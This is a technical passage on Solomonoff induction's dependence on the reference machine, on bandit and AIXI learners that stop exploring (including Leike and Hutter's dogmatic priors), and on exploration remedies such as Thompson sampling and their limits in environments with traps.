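Solomonoff saw the dependence on the machine as a way to use what a researcher already knows. In 2003, he proposed adding short definitions of useful concepts to the reference machine. Descriptions that use these concepts become shorter, which lowers the source's complexity and therefore the bound on the error. He believed that if the machine contained all the relevant prior information, the resulting probabilities were likely to be the best possible.

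For example, suppose a source takes 1,000 bits to describe on a bare machine, and 900 of those bits define the rules of a grammar. On a machine with these rules built in under a 10-bit name, the description takes 110 bits, and the bound on the total squared error falls from 693 to 76.

According to *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, which summarises Solomonoff's papers, good prediction usually requires a different universal distribution for each problem domain. In a paper on artificial general intelligence, Solomonoff listed subjectivity as one of four features of algorithmic probability, along with completeness, incomputability and diversity. He explained how to use all four to build a general problem-solving machine.

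Solomonoff's method was the training sequence, a series of problems designed to put problem-solving information into the machine. The idea goes back to the 1950s. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* notes that his early paper *An Inductive Inference Machine* stressed training sequences and using earlier solutions to solve harder problems.

If the learner is M, a training sequence is an opening chosen to help it. By the equivalence of openings and machines, teaching the learner and redesigning its machine can produce the same forecasts. But teaching is safer. A million symbols of good training data can reduce the learner's loss by up to about a million bits on a source the data describes, while a million symbols of bad training data can increase its loss by at most about 40 bits plus a constant.

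Redesigning the machine can be nearly as safe if the designer keeps the old machine available. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a machine that prints a particular string of a million random bits when its program is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. The string's probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than one half, while every other string becomes at most one bit more complex. Building in knowledge this way therefore does little harm, even when the knowledge is useless. The damage on V comes from leaving the ordinary machine only 2^(−N) of the weight.

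### Are the early forecasts arbitrary?

Solomonoff's position lets whoever designs the machine determine the early forecasts. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that a universal predictor's forecasts can follow any distribution over strings of any given length. They add that one can present any prior as a preference for simplicity, since some code gives its shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. Sterkenburg calls this the problem of variance and reports that many regard it as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. Waiting for more data is an answer only for the incomputable predictor, as Neth's dilemma shows.

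Hutter suggests putting all our scientific knowledge y in front of the new data x and predicting with M(yx). The string is then much longer than any reasonable interpreter, so the choice between reasonable machines matters less. Hutter likewise sees a subjective prior as an objective prior updated on someone's past experience.

This corrects V's bias, because a 90% coin predicts a library of scientific texts so badly that reading the library would quickly eliminate it. But someone who knows the library's length can design a machine whose favoured hypothesis agrees with M_U until the library ends and then becomes a 90% coin. Reading the library leaves the odds between this hypothesis and M_U unchanged, at 2^N to 1 in favour of the coin. Prior knowledge therefore corrects only biases that affect predictions of that knowledge, and the definition of "reasonable" has to exclude the rest.

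Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to the learner's knowledge rather than absolutely. They put this knowledge on a second input tape, q, which any program may read, and call the machine together with this tape an information vantage point. In their view, a hypothesis deserves a high weight if it is easy to reach from what the learner already has. If a better computer is available, the tape can include its interpreter, so a program needs only a pointer to it.

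Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this learner's extra loss over any predictor p on data x is at most

log2 (M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)) + c,

where the superscripts name the strings that programs can read. The first term is the information about x that p contains and q lacks. A rival that carries a billion random bits in its program gains no advantage from them, because they say nothing about the data, though they would make a bound based on the program's length useless.

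Background knowledge on a separate tape is also safer than knowledge at the start of the data. A program can ignore the tape, so false information there adds at most a constant number of bits, while an opening of length l can also add K(l) bits. But the constant c still depends on the underlying machine. On V, even the instruction to read the tape requires N extra bits, so even a large tape doesn't make up for a perverse machine.

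### The search for a natural machine

Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, which may give a mathematical way to identify them. The machine with the million-bit string can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine must read the entire string to emulate the machine that has it built in. Suppose these were the only two machines, and a random process switched from the biased machine to the ordinary one with probability 1/2 and back with probability 2^(−1,000,000) at each step. The process would spend all but about 2^(−999,999) of its time at the ordinary machine.

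Müller extends this to all universal machines. After reading one bit, a universal machine behaves like another machine, and at least one of the two possible bits leaves it universal. The process moves to the machine produced by such a bit, choosing by coin toss if both bits qualify. If the process settled into a stable long-run distribution, that distribution would give every machine a natural weight. Averaging over the machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that did not depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

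No such distribution exists. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly that the process may follow the series forever and never return. He compares the machines to a computer virus because each mostly runs slightly altered copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but Müller shows that it is not the only candidate. Any computable renaming of strings, such as one that swaps the string 0 with a million-bit string, can be applied to the output of every machine in the set. The new set has an equally stable distribution, but with the probabilities of those two strings swapped. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. His theorems cover only the emulation process, so the general claim is less secure, but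 it fits Goodman's point about "grue", since which descriptions count as simple depends on the vocabulary.

### Averaging over machines

One could also skip the search and average over all universal machines with some chosen weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies such averages and calls the weights a hyperprior. If the hyperprior gives a machine weight h, the averaged learner loses at most −log2 h bits more than the learner on that machine, on any data. For example, if the biased machine V gets half the weight and the ordinary machine U gets 2^(−10), the averaged learner loses at most 10 bits more than U's learner, however large N is.

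But Young also proves that averaging produces nothing new. An average of Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior, because multiplying out the weights gives a single mixture of all the hypotheses. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is an average over all universal machines. To show this, Young subtracts a small multiple of any such average from the given prior, which already contains the average as one of its hypotheses. The remainder, once rescaled, is another Solomonoff prior, so the given prior is a weighted average of that prior and the original average.

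The prior of V, with its million-bit bias, is therefore also an average over all universal machines, under a hyperprior that puts nearly all its weight on an equally biased machine. Averaging replaces the arbitrary choice of a machine with an arbitrary choice of hyperprior. Ranking machines by simplicity wouldn't avoid an arbitrary choice, because measuring their complexity requires choosing a machine to measure it on.

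Young uses the hyperprior mainly to learn from many separate sequences, as a language model does when it trains on separate documents. After each sequence, the learner multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave the sequence, and the new average is again the prior of some universal machine. If the machine that generates the sequences starts with weight 2^(−100), the learner's total extra loss is at most 100 bits, or at most 0.1 bits per sequence on average over a thousand sequences.

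The final weights don't depend on the order of the sequences, so a deceiver can't change them by rearranging the sequences. But to get this, the learner gives up restart hypotheses that span several sequences. Suppose each sequence is a single coin flip, and a thousand heads come before the fair flips. Every machine in the average treats the flips as independent draws from one fixed distribution, so none can represent a change after the thousandth flip. On the later flips, the learner eventually loses about 1,000 bits more than the source, less a constant. If M is given the same flips as one long sequence, its excess loss is at most about 20 bits plus a constant.

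## A learner that decides which data it sees

In the cases so far, the learner receives the data that could correct its mistakes regardless of what it believes. A learner that acts may never receive such data, because its beliefs determine its actions, which determine what it observes. A single unlucky observation can therefore mislead it permanently, even in a very simple environment.

### Two slot machines

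A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines, called arms. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's result. Suppose arm A pays out half the time and the learner knows this. Arm B pays out 60% of the time, but the learner starts with a uniform prior over B's payout rate. The learner pulls the arm with the higher estimated rate, or B if they tie.

After s successes and f failures on B, the learner's estimate for B is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), by Laplace's rule. This is at least 1/2 unless failures outnumber successes, so the learner starts with B and switches to A as soon as they do. A's results carry no information about B, so the estimate for B then stays fixed and the learner never goes back.

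Let r be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. The first pull fails with probability 0.4, and that is enough. If it succeeds, failures have to draw level, which happens with probability r, and then get one ahead, which again happens with probability r. So

r = 0.4 + 0.6 r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct because successes outnumber failures in the long run. It equals 0.4/0.6, which is the gambler's-ruin probability that a gambler with a single coin eventually goes broke in a favourable game.

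The learner settles on the worse arm, A, with probability 2/3. In those cases, it has tried B only five times on average, and it then receives an average of 0.1 fewer payouts per round than it would from B. Even if B paid out 90% of the time, the learner would still abandon it with probability 1/9. If the learner kept seeing B's results while pulling A, B's successes and failures would be equal in number again after an average of five more results.

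More data at the start reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the learner must first try B 100 times, the chance that it abandons B for good falls to about 3.5%. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has exercises on proving that such greedy learners fail with positive probability, whether they are Bayesian or simply compare average rewards.

A group of learners who share their results can fail together. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies people who each choose once, after seeing the results of everyone before them, as customers do when they read reviews. It gives the first general bounds on how often greedy choice fails. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), learners typically have a positive probability of failing in bandits with any fixed number of arms, even if they are modestly optimistic. The best-known exceptions are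 problems in which the circumstances vary from round to round and affect the rewards linearly.

### Looking ahead

The greedy learner ignores the value of information. A learner that plans ahead sometimes pulls a worse-looking arm to learn more about it, but it can also stop exploring too early.

Suppose the learner values a payout t rounds from now at 0.99^t and chooses the policy with the highest expected total. After four failures in a row on B, its estimate for B is 1/6, so one more pull loses 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of a payout on average. Even if that pull revealed B's exact rate, the learner would gain in later rounds only if that rate exceeded one half. Under the learner's posterior, the average gain per round is 1/384. The later rounds have a total weight of 99, so the information is worth at most 99/384 ≈ 0.26 of a payout, which is less than the loss. The learner therefore stops pulling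 B, and since its beliefs no longer change, it never returns.

The probability of four failures at the start is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, so this learner settles on the worse arm at least that often. A more patient learner, with a discount factor of 0.999, gives up after at most seven opening failures, and the probability of seven is about 0.16%.

The general result goes back to Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. In general, a seller who discounts future profits and chooses from finitely many prices is not. The result depends on discounting, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete when the learner doesn't discount. For this reason, a 2019 survey, *The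 Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, calls it a myth that optimal Bayesian play always leads to incomplete learning.

Harrison and colleagues also show that learning can stop while data keep arriving. In their example, the chance of selling at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give one half, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of exactly 2/3 and maximises the expected revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1, so that probability stays at 2/3. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses about 8% of the possible revenue if the first is correct and 6% if the second is. Prices that start elsewhere can also drift towards 1 and stay there. Harrison and colleagues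 modify the policy so that it avoids uninformative prices, which keeps the seller's total expected loss, relative to a seller who knows the demand, below a fixed limit.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Would a universal prior prevent such failures? Hutter's agent AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's predictor to actions. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives probabilities for these, depending on everything that has happened so far. AIXI uses a universal mixture over environments,

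ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(percepts | actions),

where a percept is an observation together with its reward. The sum runs over all lower-semicomputable environments, each with a positive weight w(ν), such as 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI takes the actions that maximise the expected discounted reward under ξ.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a universal mixture can keep AIXI on almost any course of action. They assumed finitely many actions and percepts. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, divided by the largest possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the next action of π is the only optimal one after any history in which the agent has followed π. This holds as long as the value of π under ξ,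 given that history, is still above ε.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it does so for ever after. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, the environment ν and the mixture ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the posterior weight of ξ stays at its initial value of ε/(1 + ε). The value of deviating from π is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent's expected value from deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The value of following π is above ε under both ν and ξ.

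Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the threat has a weight of 99%, and AIXI will keep following a policy even if it expects that policy to earn only 2% of the possible reward. On a bandit, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm that ever gives a reward. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get about half of them right.

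By Leike and Hutter's count, a program written for the original machine needs only about seven extra bits on the machine that produces this dogmatic prior. For a passive predictor, this difference would add at most about seven bits to the total loss over the whole sequence. But it can make AIXI lose nearly all of the available reward forever, so the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI.

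Leike and Hutter construct another bad prior for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m rounds. They build a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before the environment receives them. Every policy then looks equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior is less alarming than the dogmatic prior because its machine adds m bits to every program, whereas the length added by the dogmatic prior doesn't depend on the agent's lifetime.

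A sensible choice of machine would exclude the dogmatic prior but would not solve the whole problem. Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments, AIXI does not approach optimal behaviour. The bandit learner that looked ahead could also settle on the worse arm, even though its uniform prior contained no threat.

### Why accurate forecasts do not help

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. With probability one, the value it expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value. This on-policy convergence, like Solomonoff's theorem, holds for any environment in the mixture.

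The bandit learner can choose the worse arm despite this guarantee. Once it has settled on A, its forecast of one half is right in every round, so its extra loss is zero. Its estimate for B may be 1/3 instead of 0.6, but it never pulls B again, so it gets no observations that could correct the estimate. To choose well, the learner needs correct estimates for actions it isn't taking. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) calls this learning off-policy.

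The data leave the odds between the rival hypotheses unchanged, as with the source that prints l zeros and then 1s. But that source eventually prints a 1 whatever the learner does, whereas evidence against ν appears only if the agent disobeys. A single reward above 0 after disobeying would refute ν, but the agent never disobeys because it expects punishment.

On-policy learning is sometimes sufficient. Leike and Hutter mention an important class of environments where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, optimal Bayesian behaviour converges to the best possible. The reward it loses by exploring is then small compared with what it can gain over the long future in which it uses what it learns.

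### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the learner try the neglected arm on a schedule, whatever it believes. Suppose the greedy bandit learner must try B once every hundred rounds while it prefers A. Each try increases B's lead of successes over failures by 0.2 on average, so the learner needs five tries on average to return to B after abandoning it. It abandons B with probability 2/3 each time it starts from a tie, so it abandons B twice on average. It therefore needs about ten forced tries and loses about a hundred payouts in total before it settles on B.

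The drawback is that the learner must keep trying B forever, even if B really is worse. If B paid out 40% of the time, each forced try would lose a tenth of a payout on average. The learner can reduce this loss by spacing the tries increasingly far apart. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a learner pulls a worthless arm only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its total loss grows only logarithmically, to about 20 payouts in a million rounds. But on this schedule an unlucky learner recovers extremely slowly, because the wait doubles with each additional try.

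Agents in general environments can explore more selectively. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a modified AIXI, has phases in which it ignores reward and acts to gain as much information as possible. If its planning horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed, BayesExp's average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero for any universal prior and any environment in the mixture. Another agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that with a bounded horizon, Inq's shortfall itself tends to zero with probability one in every computable environment.

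### Optimism

An optimistic learner adds a bonus to its estimate for each arm. The bonus is large for arms it has rarely tried and shrinks as results accumulate, so a single failure cannot rule an arm out. Leike and colleagues report that optimism can also make general agents behave optimally in the long run. But the bonus has to be large enough, since some groups with mild optimism still got stuck in the studies of social learning.

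Too much optimism increases a learner's loss. The survey of two-armed bandits calculated the loss exactly for up to 2,400 rounds and for pairs of arms whose success rates differed by 0.2. Bonuses of the size that theory recommends caused five to ten times the loss of the optimal Bayesian design, and a much smaller bonus still caused about twice the optimal design's loss. Purely greedy designs did worse than almost all the others, but a design that became greedy after a short trial period did about as well as the one with the small bonus. For 2,400 rounds, the trial period lasted about 98 rounds, during which the design kept the number of failures on the two arms nearly equal.

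### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method in which the learner draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The learner then draws again. This method needs neither a schedule nor a bonus.

After one failure on B, the learner's posterior probability that B pays out more than half the time is 1/4, so a Thompson sampler pulls B with probability 1/4 in the next round. If it pulls A instead, its beliefs about B don't change, so the probability of pulling B stays at 1/4 each round until it does. This guarantees that it returns to B, after four rounds on average. After ten failures and no successes, the wait would average 2,048 rounds, but it would still end. The greedy learner's beliefs about B also stay the same while it pulls A, but it never returns to B because those beliefs lead it to choose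 A every time.

Leike and colleagues extend the method to general environments. Their agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one planning horizon, and then draws again. They prove that the expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight. This holds even if the prior is dogmatic, because the agent still occasionally draws hypotheses that contradict the threat. They do not prove a rate of convergence, and a heavily biased prior can delay recovery for a very long time.

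The agent also never stops making mistakes. Leike and colleagues describe an environment that gives a steady reward of 1/2, along with rival hypotheses in which a better path opens at some unknown time. However long the path has been closed, it might have opened since the last check. A Thompson sampler therefore keeps checking forever, though less and less often, and loses a fixed amount of reward each time.

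Thompson sampling can also explore when exploring isn't worthwhile. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.999 in every round, and exactly one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, while the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future at 0.99 chooses the known arm and, over 1,000 rounds, gets one unit less reward than it would from always choosing the best arm. A Thompson sampler tries the other arms until it finds the best one, and gets about 500 units less.

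### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these remedies assume that the learner can recover from its experiments. A bad pull on a slot machine costs one payout, but in a general environment one action may lead into a trap, where rewards are low and there is no way out. Leike and colleagues can therefore limit their agent's total loss only under a recoverability assumption, which requires that an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy can regain nearly all the value it would otherwise have had. Under this assumption, and with a suitable discount function, the average loss per round tends to zero, which no agent can guarantee without the assumption.

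Guarantees of long-run optimality still hold in environments with traps, but they are much less useful there. Once an agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with such a guarantee must explore the traps too, because any of them might contain a large reward. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions that it already considers likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

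*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves the objection as a theorem. An agent whose shortfall tends to zero in every computable environment has to try everything infinitely often. Unless it reaches a state in which near-maximal reward is assured forever, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so it ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Many agents would have to lose much of their power to act before they became unable to destroy themselves.

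An agent with a dogmatic prior can't avoid this problem by reasoning more carefully. The mixture includes the environment ν, which punishes disobedience forever, and an agent that is in ν should obey. Until the agent disobeys, its history is the same whether the threat is real or not, so any exploration rule that exposes a false threat would also trigger a real one.
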